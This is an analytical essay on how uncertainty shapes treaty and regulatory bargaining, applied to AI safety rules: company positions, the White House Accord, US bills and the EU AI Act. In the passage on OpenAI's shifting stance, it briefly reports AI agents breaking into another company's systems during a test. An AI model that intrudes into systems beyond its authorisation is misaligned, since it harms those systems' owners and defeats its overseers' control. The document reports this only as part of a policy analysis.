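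These results are less impressive than they sound because each researcher tested only the conjectures that seemed relevant to their own subject, and so may have missed cases in which uncertainty did not lead to flexible terms. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also treat uncertainty as known odds over known outcomes, and accept the criticism that governments sometimes can't list what might happen. That criticism seems especially relevant to AI.

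Koremenos, in *The Continent of International Law*, avoided hand-picking cases by studying a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations. The agreements cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. Researchers recorded each agreement's terms, including how long it lasts and how members can change or leave it. They also used background research to judge what problems the governments had faced when they negotiated it.

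Most agreements have an end date, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of the economic ones. This is surprising if one thinks that governments make their promises credible by binding themselves for as long as possible.

Koremenos (2005) offers an earlier explanation, using a formal model which predicts that governments use end dates more when they face more uncertainty or dislike risk more, and less when renegotiating is harder. All three predictions held in a random sample from the same four subjects. Koremenos (2019) goes further, arguing that under common conditions an end date is what makes a promise credible, because a government that might well break a permanent promise once it became very burdensome can still keep one for ten years.

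Koremenos analysed a smaller sample of 149 agreements in 2000 and found escape clauses, which let a member suspend its duties in certain circumstances, in 24 per cent of human rights agreements but only 5.4 per cent of economic ones. This is unexpected because many people would think governments allow the fewest exceptions on human rights.

These samples contain only agreements that governments signed. They leave out failures such as the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, where many governments wanted a binding treaty on forests but had to settle for a statement of principles. The data can therefore show that end dates and uncertainty tend to occur together in successful negotiations, but not how often an end date made an agreement possible or how often talks failed despite one.

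The measure of uncertainty is also indirect. In the 2005 study, agreements to reduce pollution counted as cases of high uncertainty because of their subject. But Britain had a much better idea of its stake in the sulphur protocol in 1985 than West Germany did in 1979. A measure based on the subject gives both the same score. A researcher who instead infers later what a government knew may be influenced by how things turned out.

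### How climate negotiators reasoned

Almost every negotiation involves some uncertainty, and almost every treaty has some flexible terms, so finding both is weak evidence that one caused the other. Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, makes this criticism and looks for better evidence in the climate talks of 1995 to 2001. If uncertainty led governments to choose flexible terms, they should have worried about it, proposed flexible terms because of it and then bargained over the details. Thompson looked for these steps in meeting summaries, government documents and interviews with participants.

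The talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 fit the theory fairly well. Governments were unsure how severe climate change would be, where it would do most harm and what different policies would cost. American, British and Canadian officials recommended flexible terms in response. Under the protocol, industrial countries took on targets for five years at a time and could renegotiate them for the next period. Regular reviews based on the latest science were almost the only term supported by every delegation that submitted a proposal.

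Countries could also choose how to meet their targets, which Thompson calls "means flexibility". They could cut emissions at home, plant forests, pay for projects abroad or buy credits from other countries. A government that later found one method too expensive could switch to another without leaving the treaty. The European Union wanted a list of compulsory policies, but most other delegations resisted it.

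Some countries also used uncertainty to delay the talks. Saudi Arabia repeatedly asked for more studies before negotiations began, and Iran and Kuwait made similar arguments. The small island states replied that uncertainty didn't justify an endless search for information. Thompson found that oil exporters and large users of fossil fuels stressed uncertainty more as a binding treaty came closer. Because the science was improving, they should have stressed it less over time if they were only reporting what they knew. This is some of the best direct evidence for Helm's claim that governments can hide their interests behind uncertainty.

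Thompson doubts that a wish to save money explains the terms of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, since Canada and the United States accepted emissions cuts of 6 and 7 per cent despite serious worries about cost. The American promise is weak evidence for this view because the Senate had voted 95 to 0 a few months earlier against joining a treaty of this kind. American negotiators therefore had reason to doubt that their country would ever have to make the cut.

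After 1997, new studies showed more clearly which countries would pay most, and those countries, including Japan and Canada, then pushed hardest for easier terms. They still spoke of flexibility, but Thompson thinks that by then they mainly wanted to pay less.

Countries that had not yet ratified the Kyoto Protocol gained power over those that had. The protocol would take effect only if the industrial countries that ratified it produced at least 55 per cent of all industrial countries' emissions. The United States, with 36.1 per cent, withdrew in 2001, which left 63.9 per cent. Russia (17.4 per cent) could then block the treaty by itself, and Japan (8.5 per cent) and Canada (3.3 per cent) could block it together. Russia threatened not to ratify, and the others nearly doubled the credit it could claim for its forests, from 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. Concessions of this kind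 reduced the average emissions cut from 5.2 per cent to about 2 per cent.

Vague terms made the 1997 deal possible, and governments then had four more years to bargain with better knowledge of their stakes. If AI negotiators agree on a testing treaty but leave the tests for later, countries that expect to do badly on them could also use the delay to bargain with better knowledge. Their position would be even stronger if the treaty's entry into force depended on one or two large countries.

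### What each clause does

Suppose a country is considering a ten-year treaty on AI testing. It has an even chance of gaining 2 a year and an even chance of losing 3 a year, and it will learn which after two years. If it must stay for all ten years, it expects to lose 5, so it refuses. If the treaty expires after two years unless both sides renew it, the country expects to lose 1 before the expiry date. Half the time it will then renew and gain another 16. It therefore expects to gain 7 overall and signs, as long as the other side will also renew. It would still sign if the renewal talks reduced the gain of 16 by less than 14.

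The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had an expiry clause. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a permanent treaty, but Italy and West Germany were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons forever without knowing how their alliances and the technology would develop. The parties agreed on a term of 25 years, after which they would decide whether to extend the treaty. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Countries without nuclear weapons used the occasion to get new promises on disarmament, including a deadline for a test ban treaty, but after that they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

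A review clause lets members change the terms of a treaty without negotiating a new one. Its effect depends on who can make changes and which members those changes bind.

| Treaty | How members can change the terms | Whom a change binds |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctica, 1959 | By unanimity, or through a conference that any voting member can call after 30 years | Nobody until all voting members ratify; after two years without that, any member can leave |
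| Seabed, 1982 | Review conference 15 years after commercial mining begins | All members, once three-quarters ratify |
| Ozone, 1987 | Reviews from 1990, at least every four years | All members, if two-thirds vote for tighter limits on chemicals already covered |
| Acid rain, 1985 | New protocol | Only countries that join the new protocol |

The earlier example of five firms shows why this matters. Two were sure to gain from a testing rule, and each of the others had a one-in-three chance of gaining 3 and would otherwise lose 3. Suppose these are yearly amounts, and the rule includes a review after one year. If a majority decides whether to keep the rule, the three winners will keep it. Each uncertain firm therefore still expects to lose 1 every year, so the review does not win its vote.

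If each firm can instead leave after the first year, an uncertain firm expects to lose 1 in that year. It will stay only if it is a winner, so it expects to gain 1 in every later year. Over three years it expects a net gain of 1, so it votes yes. But the two losers will leave after the first year, and the rule will then cover only three of the five firms. That may be acceptable if the rule mainly benefits those who follow it, but it would be much worse if the rule is supposed to stop the most careless developer.

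The ozone treaty allowed a majority to tighten the limits for everyone, a kind of power that Reagan refused to accept over the seabed. But the ozone majority also had to account for at least half of the members' CFC consumption, so small countries couldn't outvote the large ones. The reviews also dealt mainly with a shared danger, and letting a majority decide how fast to reduce that danger is less threatening than letting it decide who gets the minerals.

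An escape clause suits a member that fears temporary trouble. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country could restore a tariff if a surge of imports seriously harmed one of its industries. The countries whose exports suffered could then withdraw concessions of similar value. The threat of this response discouraged governments from using the clause whenever they felt pressure at home.

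The simplest way for a country to escape a treaty obligation is to withdraw. Parties to the Kyoto Protocol could leave on one year's notice. Canada gave notice in December 2011, when its environment minister said that meeting the target would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal clause had made the treaty easier to sign, but it also let Canada abandon its commitment when keeping it became expensive.

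Thompson suggests that the best clause depends on who is uncertain. If all members are unsure about the same thing, such as how dangerous a technology is, they need to be able to change the treaty itself. If only some members fear an unpleasant surprise, an escape clause or a choice of methods may be enough. An AI treaty could include both regular reviews of which dangers to test for and some freedom for each country in how it runs the tests.

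Flexible terms can also prevent a deal. In one of the Rational Design studies, Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach point out that when each side benefits only if the other carries out its exact promise, both may prefer rigid terms. Two countries that paused a dangerous kind of AI training would probably be in this position, since a country free to choose how it paused might choose a way that the other couldn't check.

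### Competing before the next round

Parties that know they will renegotiate have a reason to prepare for it. Suppose two countries will share 10 units at the next review, and each expects 5. Either could spend 1 unit on improving its position, perhaps by building data centres faster than it otherwise would, and so raise its share to 7 if the other did nothing. Each does better by spending the unit, whatever the other does. If both spend it, each still receives 5 but has only 4 left after the spending. With a review every two years, they would spend it five times as often as with a review every ten.

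Something like this may have happened in Antarctica. A new member gets a vote only if it carries out substantial research there, for example by building a station. The number of governments with votes rose from 12 in 1961 to 26 by the end of 1990. Many of the newcomers gained their votes during the mining talks, as the date for a possible review approached. Some may have wanted a say in how others divided the continent. But science, prestige and growing wealth could also explain the new stations, so the evidence is only suggestive.

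Targets based on past behaviour create a similar problem. If the next round's limits depend on how much each country pollutes now, a country that cuts early may get a stricter limit later. Likewise, if negotiators plan to base an AI company's future computing allowance on what it uses on the day of the review, the company has a reason to increase its use as much as possible by then.

Governments have often chosen a base year that has already passed, so that nobody can change the figures to get a better limit. The ozone negotiators met in 1987 and used production and consumption figures from 1986. The sulphur negotiators used 1980, and the climate negotiators used 1990. But a past base year also lets each party calculate more exactly how much it will have to give up, as the British did when they objected to using 1980 for sulphur.

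## AI companies bargaining over standards in the United States

American AI companies know some of their stakes in a safety rule much better than they know others. Few can predict which company will have the best model next year. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of AI models into a capability index. In 2026 it counted 17 changes in the index's top-ranked model between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. Some of those changes may have been a company overtaking its own model, so the lead may have passed between companies less often.

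Today's leading AI company can't predict its position far in advance. Suppose three companies compete, and whenever a new model takes first place, there is a 50 per cent chance that the current leader made it and a 25 per cent chance for each of the others. After two such models, the original leader has a 37.5 per cent chance of leading. After a year, its chance is about one in three, roughly the same as each competitor's. A company with far more chips or better researchers would keep more of its advantage. The company with the best model also doesn't always win the most customers.

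Other stakes change little from month to month. Nvidia knows that it sells chips, and Meta knows whether it plans to publish model weights. Any company can compare a bill's revenue threshold with its own accounts.

If Buchanan and Tullock were right, companies should find it easier to agree on testing before release than on open weights or chip exports. A 90-day wait before each release would mainly hurt companies with a model ready when the rule took effect. After that, the order of releases would stay the same, as long as foreign developers waited too. A ban on publishing weights would hurt the same companies every year.

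### Stated positions and known stakes

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compared the main policy documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Microsoft's dates from 2023, so its views may have changed. The paper found that the companies disagreed most sharply over pacing, the industry's term for slowing or stopping frontier development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, according to an Axios report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest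 problem*.

The table lists these positions alongside what each company can predict about its own business. It also includes Nvidia and the Canadian developer Cohere, whose chief executives have both joined the dispute.

| Company | Stake it can foresee | Testing and blocking releases | Audits | Open weights and pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sells access to closed models | New agency tests models and can block them | Outside assessors, assigned at random | Wants a slowdown; warned about Chinese open-weight models |
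| OpenAI | Mostly sells access to closed models | Federal centre tests models; no position on blocking | Every state law should require them | Altman supported a slowdown; warned about Chinese open-weight models |
| Google | Sells closed models, publishes some smaller ones | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body | Annual, at first on whether a company followed its own process | Endorsed open-weight models; Hassabis supported a slowdown |
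| Microsoft (2023) | Rents out data centres | Regulator licenses models and data centres | Outside testing as part of licensing | Sees a tension between openness and security |
| Meta | Earns most of its money from advertising, has published many models | No review before release | Does not mention them | Wants AI to spread quickly; opposes even a month's delay |
| Nvidia | Sells chips to most developers | – | Accepted an outside auditor in the White House Accord | Calls warnings of human extinction irresponsible |
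| Cohere | Much smaller than the American leaders | Wants guardrails, but objects to the largest companies writing them | – | – |

Many of these positions match the companies' known stakes. Meta gains little from rules that slow the spread of AI models, and it would rather let officials examine partly trained models than wait for approval at the end. Nvidia sells more chips when developers train more models. The data centre licences Microsoft supports would burden its own business, but they would also make it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

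Anthropic and OpenAI are the most useful comparison because their businesses are similar. Both sell access to closed models, and both would fall under any rule aimed at the largest developers. Their commercial positions don't explain why Anthropic wants an agency that can block a dangerous model, while OpenAI wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test models and doesn't address whether the center should be able to stop a release.

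A power to block releases is also risky for the companies, because none of them knows whose model will alarm the regulator. Google's proposal reduces that risk. A developer would certify that it had met the requirements before releasing a significantly more capable model, and officials would have no general power to refuse. Anthropic's proposal would let an official block a model that had cost billions to train, even if it was Anthropic's own.

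The stakes are much clearer in the dispute over chip exports, where everyone knows who would lose money, but the two sides remain far apart. Anthropic has pushed for controls, including a new measure to limit China's access to chips, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), and OpenAI reportedly now supports a similar push in Congress. Unlike Nvidia, neither company would lose chip sales under such controls. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia, to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By the following May, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. In late 2026 lawmakers circulated language that would permanently ban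 sales of the most advanced chips to China.

### A standards body without the government

Hassabis proposed the common standards body in an essay published in July 2026. It would be an American organization like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the securities industry regulates brokers, and would test advanced models before release. A CNN report carried by Scripps News describes the plan as a public-private partnership, with the government supervising, the industry paying and independent experts doing the work. Hassabis also wanted the staff to include representatives of open-source developers.

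In June, Trump had already signed a weaker measure, an order asking developers to give officials early access to frontier models. Stan (2026) reports in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that an earlier draft had included a much longer review period. By September, companies could voluntarily submit a model up to 30 days before release, but the White House had not said publicly which models qualified or how it reviewed them.

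Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing Hassabis's idea among themselves. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that these talks had started before Amodei's call for a slowdown, and OpenAI confirmed them on 15 September. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they had then decided to continue without the government.

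Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). How it would enforce them is still unclear.

The heads of two companies outside the group objected for different reasons. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised Trump against the idea in a phone call. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel". He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but asked who writes them and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, also said the companies had reached no consensus, and suggested they meet at once to work out standards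 with the government.

The membership fits the theory that uncertainty about who will lead makes agreement easier. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can each hope to have the best model at some point in the next year, so none can be sure that a testing rule will favour the other two. Cohere is unlikely to lead and can expect to follow rules that larger companies wrote. But the three members also all sell closed models, so their similar businesses could explain the agreement just as well.

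Competition law, which already worries the leading laboratories, is another difficulty because a private body is more exposed to antitrust claims than a public one. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and approves its rules, which protects FINRA from many of these claims. The Standards Authority would probably have less protection without federal oversight.

Companies could try to control votes on AI safety standards, as happened in an earlier dispute over building materials. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings, feared competition from plastic. They argued that burning plastic could release toxic fumes, and they recruited new members to a private fire-safety association to vote against approving plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled that Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest of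 these companies, could not avoid antitrust liability by claiming it had only been trying to influence public policy. The decision left standards bodies free to consider safety, but it made them more wary of letting competitors control the vote.

An agreement to slow down would carry more antitrust risk than an agreement on test methods. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Competitors who agreed to delay their next models might have to defend a restriction on output with a similar argument.

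A voluntary standards body also has to stop companies such as Meta from benefiting without joining. Pressure from large customers could do this, but it would also give smaller companies a stronger case that their competitors were shutting them out. Fair voting rules, low fees and seats for outsiders would weaken that complaint. Hassabis's proposal to include open-source representatives would help a little, if the companies kept it.

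The launch is expected at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to the latest reports, from late September. The working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, but he still chairs Google DeepMind and has said he will spend more time on policy.

### Six signatures at the White House

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with Trump that became known as the White House Accord. Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a four-point plan for self-regulation that focuses on independent audits and internal controls. The signatories include Meta, whose own policy statement doesn't mention outside audits, and Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said two weeks earlier that predictions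 of human extinction were not based on science.

A White House task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December its members met the companies, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI, which it had bought. According to CNA (2026), they set dates for several of the promises. By 31 December each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce how it will introduce its internal controls. These controls should include checks that models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies should have minimum standards for the controls, and they "will aim to" have an independent committee of the board review their compliance.

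The six signatories may have agreed because the terms were vague. The word "audit", for example, can mean different things. Google wants auditors to begin by checking whether a company followed its own procedures, while Anthropic wants assessors that the company didn't choose. Each could sign hoping that its own meaning would prevail.

But the accord is also nonbinding, as the news site Semafor reports in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). That alone might have been enough to get companies to sign. Suppose a company values the public trust it gains by signing at 3 units, and the burden of an audit at 1 unit if the audit is lenient and 6 if it is strict. If the accord were binding, the company would sign only if it thought the chance of a lenient audit was above 60 per cent. If it could drop out without penalty once the audit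 proved strict, it would sign at any chance above zero.

| Chance of a lenient audit | Expected gain if binding | Expected gain if it can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1.6 |
| 50% | −0.5 | 1 |
| 20% | −2 | 0.4 |

This also fits Fearon's argument that parties may quickly sign something they don't expect to bind them. Leaving would still do a company some harm, because the president and the press would notice. A company that refused to attend the ceremony would have stood out even more. Nvidia had a particular reason to attend, since it needs the administration's permission to sell advanced chips to China.

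The December meeting gives some evidence about which explanation matters more. The dates made the accord more precise and all six companies still took part, so vague timing was probably not what kept them together. However, the dates only set when a company must hire an auditor. The White House statement does not specify what the auditor may see, what it must check or whether anyone outside the company will read its findings.

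The six companies will find it harder to agree on those details if they have to write common standards. Google and Anthropic will then have to agree on what counts as an audit, and Meta may decide not to go any further. They will have little to disagree about if each company writes its own minimum standards by the end of January.

### Thresholds from California to Congress

Legislators have been writing more precise rules, and most have started with the number of calculations used to train a model. California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the federal FRONTIER Act all use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Counsel Stack, SB 53's definition includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The bills differ more in their financial tests and in the outside checks they require.

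| Bill | Financial test for the heavier duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Training cost above $100 million | Annual audit |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Revenue above $500 million a year | None |
| RAISE Act, New York | Revenue above $500 million a year | None |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | Revenue above $500 million a year | Licensed verifier |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026, large developers | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Annual audit |
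| FRONTIER Act, July 2026, very large developers | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Annual audit and a licensed verifier |

Illinois's SB 315 differs from the California and New York laws mainly in requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The federal draft of June 2026 took this idea further and would have required large developers to pass an audit twice a year.

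A company's position can change as a bill is amended, as Anthropic's did on SB 1047. In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support the bill only with amendments. It objected to creating a new state agency and to letting the state sue a company before any harm had occurred. Legislators dropped the agency and narrowed the power to sue, and in August Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because a law that covered only the largest models would miss smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

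SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, required much less. Large developers had to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but they didn't need an outside audit. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with thresholds based on what a developer spent on computing, but the final version used California's revenue threshold instead.

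A revenue threshold makes the winners and losers easy to see. According to ArcaMax, the June federal draft set the threshold at gross revenue of more than 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. The July bill instead combined revenue with spending, which changed who would have the heavier duties. The June draft would have exempted a start-up that had trained a frontier model and earned 40 million dollars a year but had spent 1.5 billion on AI over three years, while the July bill would make it a large developer. An older company that earned 600 million a year but had spent 800 million on AI over three years would have met the June threshold but would not be a large developer under the July bill.

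The July bill also required only the very large developers to hire a licensed verifier, which spared smaller companies the least predictable duty. Rep. Trahan's office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* shows that the June version would have required every large developer to hire one. An ordinary auditor checks whether a company follows its precautions, and a verifier also judges whether those precautions are good enough. Under Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), they are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

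The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials raise these thresholds later but not lower them. A company below a threshold would know that it could cross it only by growing. This certainty would help small developers plan, but it would also leave regulators unable to reach a cheap but dangerous model without a new law, which was the gap Newsom had pointed to.

No company can predict which one would face an emergency order. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, nearly as long as the average stay at the top of Epoch's index, so a company that had just taken the lead could lose most of its time there.

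The bill limits this gamble. The Secretary would usually have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. These limits make the worst outcome less severe, so a risk-averse developer has more reason to accept the Secretary's power.

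### What companies would get in return

The industry's main aim in Congress has been preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. For a company that operates in every state, preemption works like a side payment. Suppose federal audits would cost a company 3 a year and complying with many different state laws costs it 5. If the federal law replaced all the state laws, the company would gain 2. If the federal law replaced only the weaker ones, saving the company 1, it would lose 2.

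The scope of this concession has changed with each draft. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a three-year restriction on state laws in the June draft. In a letter, 203 legislators from 42 states opposed it. The July bill narrowed the restriction to catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but it would still have stopped states from imposing new duties like those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

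Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits, preferred the July version to the June one. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Purser praised the July version's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions.

In the November elections, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. On 19 November Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, published a new outline that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month.

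Companies now have to guess whether they would do better under this bill, a later one or none. Democrats lack the 60 votes to end a Senate filibuster, so Republicans can still block a bill. But states can act without Congress. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the group's assumptions.

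Matt Schruers, the group's president, said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies want a consistent national approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Anthropic's position leaves more room for a deal with the Democrats because the company opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal.

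### Advantage, belief and fear

Critics accuse the leading companies of regulatory capture, shaping rules to serve themselves instead of the public. Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs explains why this could be profitable. But companies may also support safety rules because they believe AI is dangerous or expect worse rules if they refuse.

Many AI companies take positions that match the stakes they can foresee, as would be expected if they wanted a commercial advantage. Nvidia opposes limits on its chip sales, while closed-model developers warn about open-weight competitors. The best open-weight models are often cheaper to use than the leading closed American ones, and a Mozilla report of September 2026 estimated that they were just over four months behind. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of the calls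 for a slowdown was "very suspicious".

A slowdown that bound only American companies would be a poor way to protect that lead, because Chinese developers could close a four-month gap while their competitors waited. The commercial explanation is more plausible if the companies expect to slow China as well, and Anthropic and OpenAI do support tighter limits on chip exports. Combined with a slowdown, those limits could preserve the American lead.

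Some positions also cut against a company's interest:

- Anthropic supports a power to block its own releases, and it wants assessors assigned at random, which would prevent it from choosing a friendly one.
- Google sells closed models but endorsed open-weight ones, although it also publishes some.
- OpenAI wants every state law to require independent audits, which would add to its costs in states that don't yet require them.
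- Musk supported SB 1047, which would probably have covered xAI.

Such support is only moderate evidence of sincerity. A company loses little by endorsing a power that Congress is unlikely to create soon. Musk was also in a public dispute with OpenAI, which the bill would have covered too. The evidence would be stronger if a company kept supporting a rule after the rule began to cost it money, for example by accepting an order to withdraw its best model.

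Companies can also sincerely hold beliefs that benefit them commercially. Loke thinks they have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, considers many of their beliefs genuine but doesn't want them to form a "safety cartel". Self-serving bias, as in the lawsuit experiments, could produce such beliefs without any dishonesty.

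Companies should be more willing to accept mild rules when they fear that strict ones are likely. OpenAI's record partly fits this. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked for federal rules instead. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and states went on to pass their own. By November 2026 OpenAI was treating state laws as a step toward a national standard and had said what each should contain. But by then its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, so genuine alarm could also explain the change.

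The Standards Authority fits less well. The three companies went on with their plan even after the executive order stalled, which reduced the immediate threat of federal oversight. Trump was dismissing warnings about AI as "hoaxes" at the time. If the companies were acting from fear, they must have feared Congress, the states or liability after an accident.

Fear of a new law also gives each company a reason to let the others sign. Suppose signing the White House Accord costs a company 1, and a strict law would cost it 8. If six signatures reduce the chance of that law from 60 to 40 per cent, each company saves 1.6 on average. But if a company's own signature reduces the chance by only 5 points, signing saves it 0.4, which is less than signing costs. Pressure from the president is a simpler explanation for the six signatures than fear of a new law, which explains them only if each company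 thought that staying out would make the law much more likely.

The White House has sometimes opposed even the mildest rule it could get companies to accept. In February 2026 it told the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. A company that feared state laws at that point could reasonably have hoped that the federal government would stop them, so it would have had less reason to offer concessions.

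No single motive explains the positions of all seven companies. Known commercial stakes explain those of Nvidia, Meta and Cohere well. They are a poor explanation for why Anthropic wants stronger powers than OpenAI does, which seems more likely to come from different beliefs about risk. Fear of worse rules best explains the industry's long campaign for preemption, since a company that only wanted strong safety rules would have no reason to remove stronger state ones.

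Companies have answered the charge of self-interest mainly by pointing to the thresholds that exempt smaller developers. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman proposed licences for the most capable models and said regulators should not slow smaller start-ups or open-source developers. In October 2025, after a White House adviser accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below 500 million dollars and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company would gain nothing by harming them.

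This is a good answer to the claim that such laws are meant to crush start-ups, but a weaker answer to Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules. A company below the threshold today might cross it in three years and have to follow test methods that its largest competitors had already built their systems around.

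## European Union rules and agreements between states on AI

A company that wants to sell in the European Union can't opt out of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, whereas it could refuse to sign the White House Accord and carry on much as before. Bargaining over the Act has therefore mostly been about whom it covers and when its duties begin.

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The draft set duties according to how people would use an AI system, with the heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending and medical devices. ChatGPT was released in 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of general-purpose models, regardless of how customers used the models.

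### The dispute of late 2023

An EU law also needs approval from the Council, where national governments vote. In October 2023, negotiators for the two bodies seemed close to a deal that would put extra duties on the most powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected any binding duties on the models themselves, and one negotiating meeting broke up early. In a joint paper, the three governments argued that the risks lie in how AI is used, not in the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation", in which developers would follow codes of conduct and publish descriptions of their models, with no penalties at first.

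France and Germany each had a promising company to protect. Mistral, a Paris start-up less than a year old, had just released its first open-weight model. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advised the company and owned shares in it. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, announced more than 500 million dollars of funding that November. Italy had no developer of similar prominence.

If the French government had known that Mistral would stay small, the October plan would have suited it, because the extra duties would have raised costs for OpenAI and Google but not for Mistral. Opposing the duties made commercial sense only if Mistral had a fair chance of growing large enough for them to apply. Suppose the duties are worth 3 to France if they don't apply to Mistral and −7 if they do. France then opposes them if it thinks the chance that they will apply is above 30 per cent. The governments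 may also have believed their own argument, since the Commission's first draft had taken the same approach.

Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments. The three countries had nearly half of the EU's population and could cause a long delay, but they needed another ally for a veto.

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-weight models. If the model poses a "systemic risk", the developer must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold that American legislators later chose. By most estimates, GPT-4 exceeded this threshold and Mistral's models were still below it.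 Emmanuel Macron, the French president, complained that Europe might end up regulating things it no longer produced, but all 27 governments approved the text in February 2024.

### A threshold that can move

In 2023, the 10²⁵ threshold settled which companies would have the extra duties, but not for long. Suppose a company's largest model takes half that much computation, and that amount quadruples each year. The company will reach the threshold in six months. If the Commission raised the threshold tenfold, the company would take a little over two years to reach it.

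The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, although Parliament or the Council can block the change. It can raise or lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, whereas officials under the American FRONTIER Act could only raise the thresholds. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because many European businesses use it, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model is harmless.

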